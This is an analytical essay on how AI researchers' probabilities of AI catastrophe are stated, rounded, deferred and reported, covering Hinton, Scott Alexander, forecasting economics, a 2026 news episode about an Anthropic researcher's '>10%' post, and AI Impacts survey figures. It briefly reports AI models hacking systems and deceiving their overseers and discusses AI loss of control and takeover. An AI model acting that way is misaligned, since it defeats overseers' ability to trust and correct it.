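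Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. Hinton said that if someone told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on. Few people would board at 1% either, so his argument doesn't require the 10% to be accurate. It still assumes that the risk is far above that of an ordinary bus ride, and a critic can fairly ask how he knows that.

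### Deference or self-censorship

It may seem odd that someone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not can sincerely answer 10–20%, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose his own estimate is 55% and the other people he listens to average 5%. Both numbers are made up, as he has said only "more than 50%" and hasn't said what his colleagues think. If he gives his own view a quarter of the weight, he gets:

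0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 5% = 13.75% + 3.75% = 17.5%

With the same two inputs, he would get 10% if he gave his own view a tenth of the weight, and 20% if he gave it three-tenths. Some forecasters average odds rather than probabilities, which gives small probabilities more influence. With that method, he would get about 10%, the bottom of his range, if he gave his own view a quarter of the weight.

It is reasonable to call this honest deference. Hinton knows many people who understand the technology as well as he does, and some of them put the risk much lower. Unless he has reason to think they are more biased or less careful than he is, their disagreement is evidence that he has made a mistake. He also told the METR audience exactly what he was doing.

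Hinton's wording at METR fits this less well. He said, in the present tense, that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50% and that he doesn't say it. Someone who had fully taken his colleagues' views into account would say he used to think so. Hinton seems to hold two estimates at once, one from his own understanding of AI and one that allows for his being wrong.

The two-ticket test would show which of the two numbers he acts on. He would choose between a ticket that pays a prize if the catastrophe happens and one that pays the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red, where 30 of the 100 balls are red. He should choose the catastrophe ticket if he believes 55%, and the urn ticket if he believes 17.5%.

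Without an answer to that, the most natural reading is that Hinton sincerely offers 10–20% as a combined estimate and chooses to withhold his own. The combined estimate is probably the better guide for someone deciding how much to worry, but a listener who wants to know what Hinton himself believes after decades of work on neural networks needs the higher figure. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes only the "more than 50 percent" in the main text of its entry on him and labels it a personal estimate, while Constantin gives the 10–20%.

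If Hinton withholds his own estimate, he can also mislead colleagues who want to defer to him in turn. Suppose a colleague's circle averages 5%, and she gives that circle three-quarters of the weight and Hinton one quarter. If he tells her 55%, she arrives at 17.5%, as he did. If he tells her 17.5% and she takes it for his own estimate, she arrives at about 8%, because she has counted the sceptical opinions twice, once directly and once through him. If everybody in the field reported only combined estimates, the figures would converge without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

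### Scott Alexander's rounded 20%

After somebody misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set them all down in *My AI Opinions* so that he could refer people to it when they asked. Besides p(doom), it covers questions such as when he expects AI to do most knowledge work, how likely a treaty is and whether 2100 will look like utopia.

His estimates of the danger centre on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given how much effort companies now put into safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross that point will want to eliminate humanity. With only the effort that normal corporate incentives would produce, he puts the chance at 50%. If the first such AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that the future goes permanently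 wrong in another way, such as an abhorrent regime that controls the AI.

Together, these figures give a 44% chance of either outcome (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%), which is very close to Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. The match is rough because the two men made different assumptions, but anyone who compared only Alexander's p(doom) of 20% with Christiano's listed 50% would think they disagreed a great deal.

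Alexander also explains how he arrives at a round number. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger entirely, his 20% estimate would fall to 12%. He rejects that calculation because he expects a pause mostly in situations that were safer anyway, and because much of its effect would be to delay the danger. He writes that his real figure is probably a few points above 20% without a pause, and a few points below 20% once he accounts for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed at numbers as specific as 18%. He admits that he may be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", meaning one that doesn't sound too high or too low.

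This is a rare direct admission that an audience's reaction affects a stated number. The adjustment is tiny compared with his uncertainty, and he explains it to his readers, so it is hardly deceptive. But because of the rounding, someone who saw only the two 20s would conclude that the possibility of a pause made no difference to his estimate.

He also adjusts for other people's opinions. He says most alignment specialists are more pessimistic than he is and most other AI experts and ordinary people are less so, and he gives the two sides about equal weight. He prefers the later of two forecasts for when AI will arrive, partly for what he calls "cowardly" reasons, meaning he is wary of straying too far from what outsiders think. Like Hinton, he seems unsure how much of his deference is good reasoning and how much is timidity.

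A standing statement only helps people who read it, and Christiano's didn't stop list-makers from using the 50%. A researcher who has written one may also still describe risk without numbers later. In September 2026, Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). "Meaningful" could describe any of the percentages he published in 2023.

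### Coxon's claim about the press

Alexander and Hinton described their own adjustments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that same month, wrote on X that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to hear them, but he named nobody in the post and quoted nothing they had said.

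Several people with inside knowledge backed Coxon in the posts Zeteo collected. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called this a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

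These posts support Coxon's claim that people in the labs are afraid. They give much weaker support to Coxon's other claim, that executives talk differently to journalists, because none of the three described an executive doing so. Zeteo's writers took the replies as a sign that researchers had been "holding it in". That may be right, but people who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to reply, and those who agreed were now speaking under their own names, some while still working for the companies.

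Executives' public statements are mixed evidence on whether they play down their fears. Amodei's 25% isn't reassuring, and a chief executive who wanted to hide his fears wouldn't have volunteered it. His wording fits Coxon's description better, since "really, really badly" is a mild way to refer to something that may include everyone's death. Coxon wrote about phrasing, not percentages, so an executive could give an honest figure and still soften his language in the way Coxon describes.

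When a researcher's private and public remarks differ, either could be the adjusted version. People exaggerate among friends, and someone who sounds terrified over lunch may give a calmer, more considered answer the next day. Coxon assumes the frightened version is the true one, but nobody else can check this without knowing who said what.

Huang has made the opposite accusation. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and called AI leaders irresponsible for scaring the public. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, had already responded to the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, writing that he would give up all his equity for a 1% higher chance of getting out of the situation alive. He didn't have to give anything up to say this. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, though a sincere estimate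 can still be inaccurate.

All the evidence that AI researchers soften or sharpen their answers is testimony. Hinton and Alexander spoke about themselves, Coxon about unnamed colleagues, and Huang about rivals whose private views he can only guess at. No known study has measured the gap by comparing the same researchers' anonymous and on-the-record estimates of the same risk. No researcher is known to have admitted the opposite of what Hinton did in his METR remark, that his own estimate is lower than the one he gives in public.

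### Reputation and contests

Economists have studied the same problem in professional forecasters of growth and inflation. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen worked out what a forecaster would do if she cared about her reputation or about winning a contest, as well as accuracy.

Each forecaster in their theory has two pieces of information. Everybody shares the first, which is the consensus expectation before anyone does private research. (Statisticians call this the prior.) The second is a private signal, the result of her own research, which is right on average but contains some error. An honest forecast is a weighted average of the two:

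honest forecast = w × private signal + (1 − w) × consensus

The weight w is τ / (τ + ν), where τ is the precision of her signal and ν is the precision of the consensus. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a less noisy signal gets more weight. If the consensus for next year's growth is 2%, her signal is 4%, and the two are equally precise, then w is one half and she should forecast 3%.

Now suppose that her career depends on looking well informed. Once the actual growth figure is out, clients will judge how close her signal was to it. They can't see the signal, but if they think she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that it was 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they thought her signal was 3%, and she forecasts 2.5% to give that impression. This reduces her weight on the signal from one half to one quarter and moves her forecast towards the consensus.

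Shading a forecast works only while clients trust the forecaster. Once they recognize the shading, they correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that when clients know what to expect, forecasts are imprecise rather than shaded. She can credibly give only a rough forecast, such as that growth will be above average. In this theory, then, caring about reputation can lead to vague answers as well as cautious ones.

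A winner-take-all contest has the opposite effect. Only the closest forecast wins, and forecasts near the consensus have more rivals nearby. A forecaster therefore does better by moving away from the crowd, even though this makes her forecast less accurate on average. With a very large number of contestants, her best weight on the signal, k, is the positive solution of νk² + τk − τ = 0. When the two precisions are equal, k is about 0.62.

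| What the forecaster wants | Weight on her signal | Her growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| To be accurate | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| To look well informed to clients who trust her | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| To win a contest with many rivals | 0.62 | 3.2% |

David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum tested a similar idea on real forecasters in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999). In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they bring in when they are right, so forecasters with identical information will disagree on purpose.

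For example, suppose ten forecasters all think there is an 80% chance of growth and a 20% chance of recession, and those who are right share a prize. If all ten predict growth, each can expect 8% of the prize. One who switches to recession can expect 20%, because she would have the prize to herself if she were right. If a second forecaster also switches, all ten can expect 10%, and no one else gains by switching. Two forecasters are then publicly predicting a recession they think is unlikely.

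The three economists used 20 years of US growth forecasts from the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a survey that names its forecasters and their employers. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly made forecasts far from it. As the model predicts, the size of the gap varied with the kind of firm they worked for. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, were furthest from the consensus.

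The study measured how far independents stray from the consensus, but their motive is still an inference. People who like to disagree may be more likely to work for themselves, in which case independents would stray further even if they didn't care about publicity.

The effect of reputation may also change over a career. Owen Lamont's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002) found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. One explanation is that they had less to lose. Hinton, who is 78, describes his position differently. The Greek news site iefimerida quotes him in *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* ("Humanity might have been better off without AI") as saying that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to risk all of it.

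### Executives, employees, campaigners and sceptics

These theories apply only partly to p(doom), because they all depend on an outcome that everybody eventually sees. An economic forecaster may lose clients when the annual growth figures show that a forecast was badly wrong. A researcher who correctly predicted extinction could not be rewarded for it, because nobody would be left to do so.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project Tetlock is helping to run, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People could check the forecasts of smaller disasters within a few years. Until then, audiences have little way to judge whether a researcher is well informed except by comparing her figure with other people's. Researchers therefore probably feel a stronger pull towards the consensus than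 economists do.

The consensus she feels pulled towards depends on her audience. An employee of an AI company may have colleagues who mostly put the risk above 10% and relatives who have never thought about it. If she wants both groups to take her seriously, she will sound more worried at work than on television. Coxon reported this pattern, but the theory gives no reason to treat what she says at work as her honest view. A consensus can also change. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a 2025 collection of interviews, Hinton said the biggest change in recent years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now call AI dangerous. When Hubinger backed Coxon, less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post, he was not the first person from Anthropic to say such a thing that night.

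Executives have conflicting incentives. A high figure may make a company's products sound powerful and its leaders sound responsible, which is what people mean when they call the warnings marketing. It may also frighten customers and prompt regulation. A low figure reassures investors but could look reckless after an accident. An executive could have a selfish reason for almost any answer, so a motive is very weak evidence that a particular answer is insincere.

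Campaigners compete for attention, so the contest theory suggests that they gain from figures that stand out. Harford mentions Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who built his reputation by heavily advertising his correct forecasts. A campaigner against AI can't build a reputation that way on a forecast of extinction, but an alarming number can bring in members and donations before anything happens. A campaigner who wants to persuade legislators, however, has to avoid sounding like a crank. Unlike the forecasters in the contest theory, campaigners also want to change the outcome. They have a reason to strengthen a warning if they hope it will prevent a disaster, and to soften it if they think panic would lead to bad laws.

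Sceptics have the same motives. In a debate where many people say 10%, an answer of 0% stands out as much as 99.9% does. Huang's company also sells the chips that AI developers need. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Hinton pointed to this commercial interest in an interview with CNN. Hinton's point is no better as an argument than Huang's remark about ulterior reasons, because both men would have to be judged on their evidence even if both accusations were true.

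Huang and Hinton may also disagree by less than their figures suggest. Geo News reports that Huang's claim of virtually no chance was about extinction by 2030, while Hinton's 10–20% on Radio 4 was for the next 30 years. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030, which is close to Huang's answer, and less than 5% by 2050. Huang and Hinton disagree more clearly about the next decade, for which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable".

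## From one post to world headlines in September 2026

The 10% that Hinton called "not unreasonable" on *Newsnight* came from a reply Hubinger had posted on X less than a day earlier to back up a colleague who had just resigned. News sites from Sweden to Kenya were soon reporting the reply.

### The posts

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. (Some reports give the date as 9 September because it was already Wednesday in Europe.) He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces much of his thread. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI "earnestly believe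 that it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In the same post, which contained no percentage, he complained that executives soften their phrasing for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a follow-up post he wrote that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

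This figure is clearer than most p(doom) figures. Hubinger named the event and the period, and "personally" suggests he was giving his own estimate. He gave no upper limit, so a colleague at 11% and one at 60% could both have written the same thing. He also didn't give the chance that anyone builds superintelligence in those ten years, so readers can't tell how dangerous he thinks it would be.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems as they become more capable, joined the discussion the same day. He gave no number, but wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

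The view counts give little reason to think the number drew people in. In the copies that Zeteo published on 10 September, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the Coxon post it answered had 24.1 million. The opening post of Coxon's thread, which announced his resignation without giving any figure, had passed 110 million when Axios wrote about it that week. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* later put it at nearly 150 million. The comparison is rough because the first post in a thread usually gets the most views.

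### Nine reports of one figure

Hubinger's two posts included five details that reporters could keep or omit. His estimate was personal, was a lower limit, covered ten years and concerned future systems, and he thought the current risk was low.

Much of the coverage was careful. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted most of the first post and explained that superintelligence was still theoretical. Nairobi Law Monthly ran what appears to be the BBC's report, which also covered the follow-up. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* covered both posts. The Indian newspaper Financial Express did too, and stated that the figure was not Anthropic's. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* included all five details in the text, under a headline about a "double-digit" risk.

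Other writers changed or left out part of the claim. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), on the San Francisco news site SFist, dropped "more than" from the headline and the opening sentence. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), in the newsletter Not-Ship, quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), at Axios, said that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance". India.com's headline, *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?*, gave a date but no percentage.

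In the table, "yes" means that the detail appears somewhere in the account of Hubinger's posts, even if the headline left it out.

| Report | "Personally" | "More than" | Ten years | Future systems | Low current risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Financial Express | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nairobi Law Monthly (BBC text) | As "he believes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
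| Outlook India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asianet Newsable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maxwell (SFist) | Yes | Only in quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India.com | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shendruk (Not-Ship) | Only in a quotation | Yes | In a quotation, then "by 2030" | No | No |
| Scribner (Axios) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but citing a safety report |

These nine reports illustrate the coverage, but they aren't a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often journalists in general dropped a given detail. Several are included because they differ from the others. The reports also aren't independent. For example, Maxwell cites CBS and the BBC, and Outlook India borrows quotations from CBS. A systematic content analysis would draw a random sample of the coverage, have two people code each report independently, and score headlines separately from text.

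Even so, the table shows that the text of the articles kept most of the details that qualified the figure. The one most often missing was the low current risk. The worst changes were in headlines and in writers' own paraphrases.

Some of the changes made the claim less alarming. Dropping "more than" turned a lower limit into a best guess, which makes Hubinger sound less worried than he may be. Maxwell's opening sentence also added "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated. If, for example, the risk is 10% without safeguards and 2% with them, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall risk is 6%, well below what Hubinger claimed.

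Changing the date has the opposite effect. If the ten-year risk is exactly 10% and is spread evenly, the risk up to the end of 2030 is only about 4.4%. If a 10% risk by the end of 2030 continued at the same pace, it would grow to about 22% over the full ten years. So Shendruk's "by 2030" more than doubles the claim, in an article that criticises other people for being careless with such numbers.

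Her slip probably came from Coxon's "end of the decade", which is easy to confuse with Hubinger's "next decade". The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributes the result to Coxon, who had made no such estimate. The summary under the headline attributes each claim correctly.

Some headlines gave a different impression of who was speaking or how sure he was. Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen* introduced the estimate to Swedish readers with a word that can mean "the Anthropic boss", which could make them think of Amodei. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asked why companies fail to act "despite knowing" that AI could kill everyone, although the estimate was a probability and came from Hubinger, not the companies.

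The "it" that Hubinger put at ">10%" refers back to "AI could kill all humans", so many outlets reported a more than 10% chance that AI "could" do so. Read literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than saying it is that likely to happen. He almost certainly meant the chance of it happening, since he was supporting a warning about people dying. Financial Express merged the two sentences into one and printed the result in quotation marks as though he had written it.

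News outlets differed on whether to feature the percentage. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, led with Coxon's accusation, and the summary below it mentioned the missing alignment plan but no figure. Tom's Hardware put the number in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and added that this was slightly less than the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs.

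### Blunder, sales pitch or old news

According to Axios, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or calculated fear marketing by a company weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios thought he had only repeated what leading figures in AI had been saying for years.

The post reads as unplanned. Hubinger wrote it quickly, conceded that his employer had no plan for the problem he works on, and put his reassurance about current models in a separate post. Anthropic declined to comment on what its staff had written, according to Dagens PS, which drew on the BBC.

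But Marks and Anna Wang repeated the substance within a day, so the view wasn't Hubinger's alone. At the end of September, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cited reports of a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, in which the company warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the phrase is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it does show that the company was prepared to put the idea in writing for shareholders. If Hubinger made a mistake, it was probably to write for readers used to such percentages when tens of millions of other people were about to see the post.

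The charge that these warnings are marketing has a strong and a weak version. Richard Seymour makes the strong one in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that when insiders warn of extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the weak one in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the danger may be real and the alarm sincere, but thinks that because an AI that can wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf", the warnings help to sell the technology whether or not anyone intends them to.

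The timing supports them, because Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the UN on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of it could be public relations ahead of the share sales.

Coxon's finances, however, are good evidence that he wasn't advertising Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which draws on an Axios interview, reports that Anthropic staff must complete six months before their shares vest, and that he left after four. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had just publicly accused OpenAI of irresponsibility. This evidence doesn't apply to Hubinger, who supplied the number and stayed at Anthropic.

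Dagens PS offers the best defence of Hubinger, which is that his job is to solve the problem and he presented the figure as an admission of failure. A company that wanted to impress investors would more naturally claim to have built something powerful that it can control. Seymour could answer that a technology too powerful to control sounds even more impressive. But if claiming control and admitting failure both count as advertising, it is hard to think of anything an AI company's employee could say about the risk that wouldn't.

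Serazio's version doesn't depend on motive, so showing that the warnings are sincere wouldn't refute it. He would need evidence that extinction warnings raise sales or share prices, but he offers none. His own research hints at the opposite for ordinary customers, since the themes he reports from more than seventy television advertisements for AI include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Investors may respond differently. But after the posts, Sam Altman cited safety concerns when he told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to sell shares in 2026. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon's post in its headline with delaying a trillion-dollar share offering, but the article leaves open whether OpenAI had already planned to wait. Anthropic carried on, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it had filed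 its prospectus with the US regulator by late October.

Not all hostile critics accept the marketing theory. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues that the companies could stop developing the riskiest kinds of AI agent with almost no effect on projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. His view and Seymour's can't both be the main explanation, because Newport has the companies acting against their commercial interest and Seymour has them serving it.

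Several critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, says people may miss the risks of economic and social disruption. Such distraction could be a real problem, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are sincere or correct.

A good deal of public evidence supports the reading Axios preferred, that the post was a plain statement of an old view. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger in 2014. The Bloomberg columnist Olson notes that Anthropic's leaders have been known for years to think AI could annihilate civilisation. Amodei had given his 25% estimate a year earlier.

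Hubinger's statement was more specific than most earlier ones. He wrote about everyone dying within ten years, whereas Amodei had given no deadline or exact event. People in this part of the field have long believed that AI could kill everyone, though AI researchers in general do not agree on this. Even so, it was unusual for the person in charge of alignment science at a leading company to publicly give a probability above 10% for so short a period.

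Of the three readings, this one explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It doesn't explain why the posts caused such a stir when earlier warnings hadn't. Olson points to the models that had recently hacked into other systems and deceived their overseers, and to growing public doubts about AI and data centres. Ball suggests the posts were the last straw at a time of general unease. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses made after the fact.

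### Cantrill's charge of irresponsibility

In *The contagion of fear*, Bryan Cantrill (2026), who co-founded the computer company Oxide, writes that he has never seen technologists sow fear as irresponsibly as they now do about AI and extinction. His complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He begins by confessing to a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends walked into a packed computer lab and announced that a virus was spreading. Students screamed, yanked out cables and lost work in the week before finals. When the friends admitted it was a prank, some people didn't believe them.

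He argues that the public can't check claims about bioweapons or critical infrastructure and has to trust experts, so experts have a duty to be cautious. Coxon mentioned both dangers without elaborating and isn't an expert on either. Fear then spreads faster than evidence, until people take the number of frightened experts as evidence.

Cantrill also disputes the danger itself. In his view, engineering takes more than intelligence, because somebody has to act in the physical world. He writes that robots can't do that work today and don't seem likely to within the period the warnings cover. He adds that AI runs on physical systems that people built and control. He made a similar case in his talk *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023).

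His prank is a fair comparison for how fear spreads, but not for blame, because he knew there was no virus, while Hubinger seems to mean what he wrote. The argument about human control looks weaker after a summer in which AI tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all carried out hacks, according to CBS. Those attacks were digital, so they don't refute Cantrill's point about robots. But that point wouldn't reassure someone who worries about an AI getting people to do the physical work by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

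In July, Jordyn Abrams (2026) had given a more concrete reason for caution in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. A man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco in April, and the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. One attack can't show that warnings cause violence, since the attacker might have found another justification, but it is the kind of harm Cantrill has in mind.

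Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, agrees with Cantrill and proposes a remedy. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, wants lab employees to explain how things could go wrong without giving a probability, because a percentage implies expertise and data that nobody has. This seems unlikely to satisfy Cantrill. He writes that Coxon claimed a risk above 10% and that Hubinger agreed, but in the post Coxon warned people without giving a figure, much as Gold recommends. Cantrill's objections about missing expertise and detail still apply to Coxon.

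Two other sceptics were more forgiving. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall mocks the lab employees' percentages as late-night dormitory talk ("I'm an under 10% guy; I'm an over 10% guy"), but he thinks "They're just trying to scare us" is too comfortable a reply. Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, believes that Coxon exaggerates how soon AI could do such things, yet finds his account of the labs disconcerting and plausible. These responses partly answer Cantrill's charge, because Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues feared even if he is a poor guide to bioweapons.

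Coxon's earlier thread also suggests an answer to Cantrill's complaint. He urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions", and they could hardly do that without explaining what frightens them.

### After the headlines

Few of the people who spoke up after Hubinger gave a percentage of their own. Marks, Wang, Wolfe and Christiano did not, and the main exception was Huang, who gave 0%.

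Over the following days, Coxon narrowed some of his claims and sharpened others. He said on CNN that he was afraid of AI "making itself more intelligent", not of what current models can do, which matches Hubinger's follow-up. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. But he also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He wrote in a later post, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

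Company leaders talked more about the pace of development than about probabilities. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge in public attention that began with Coxon's post and grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. The post and the calls came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much of the surge was due to Hubinger's figure.

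In a September interview, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, a LessWrong post by Nate Soares (So8res, 2026). By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon's concerns were mainly about Anthropic, and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". Soares has argued for years that companies should stop building such systems, so he is not a neutral witness. If the quotation is fair, Amodei may not have changed his mind, since a person could call 25% "not all that high", but most viewers would probably imagine a much smaller number.

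There are no reports that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other AI company has changed its rules on what employees may say in public, though a company could do so without announcing it. Marks and Wang had both labelled their posts as personal. Hubinger wrote "we" in one sentence and "I personally" in the next, and Anthropic left reporters to work out which of his claims were also the company's.

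## How surveys of AI researchers become headlines

When Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, he didn't specify how many people he was speaking for. Reporters who want to know how common such fears are usually cite the surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Depending on which figure they pick, reporters can write that AI researchers see a 5% risk, that they see a 10% risk, or that half of them see a risk of at least 10%.

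### Ten answers, several headlines

Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of an AI catastrophe: 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 80%. There are three common ways to sum them up:

- The median is the middle of the list. Here it lies between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5%, so it is 5%.
- The mean is the total divided by the number of people. 132 divided by ten is 13.2%.
- The threshold share is the share of people at or above a chosen level. Four of the ten gave 10% or more, so the share at 10% is 40%.

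An editor could truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, that researchers put the risk at 13% on average, or that four in ten see a risk of at least 10%. The editor could also truthfully write that six in ten put the risk at 5% or more, or that six in ten put it at 5% or less.

The mean depends heavily on the person who said 80%. If she had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to 7.2%, while the median and the threshold share would stay the same. The threshold share depends on the exact wording of the threshold. Only two people gave *more than* 10%, so an editor who changes "at least" to "more than" reports 40% when the true figure is 20%. This mistake also matters in real surveys, because respondents like round numbers.

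### What AI Impacts asked

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next round, in autumn 2023, which widened the pool to six conferences and journals. The researchers wrote to around 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

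Respondents answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. For the outcomes question, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other kind asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It came in several wordings, and nobody saw more than one:

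- The general wording named "future AI advances" as the cause.
- The control wording named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year wording, new in 2023, was the general one with a deadline.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024. The results came out in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026). The researchers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people they had invited by mistake.

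| Round and question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, outcomes ("extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022, general | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Under 50% |
| 2022, control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | At least 50% |
| 2023, outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 41–50% |
| 2023, control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
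| 2023, 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41–50% |
| 2024, three wordings combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

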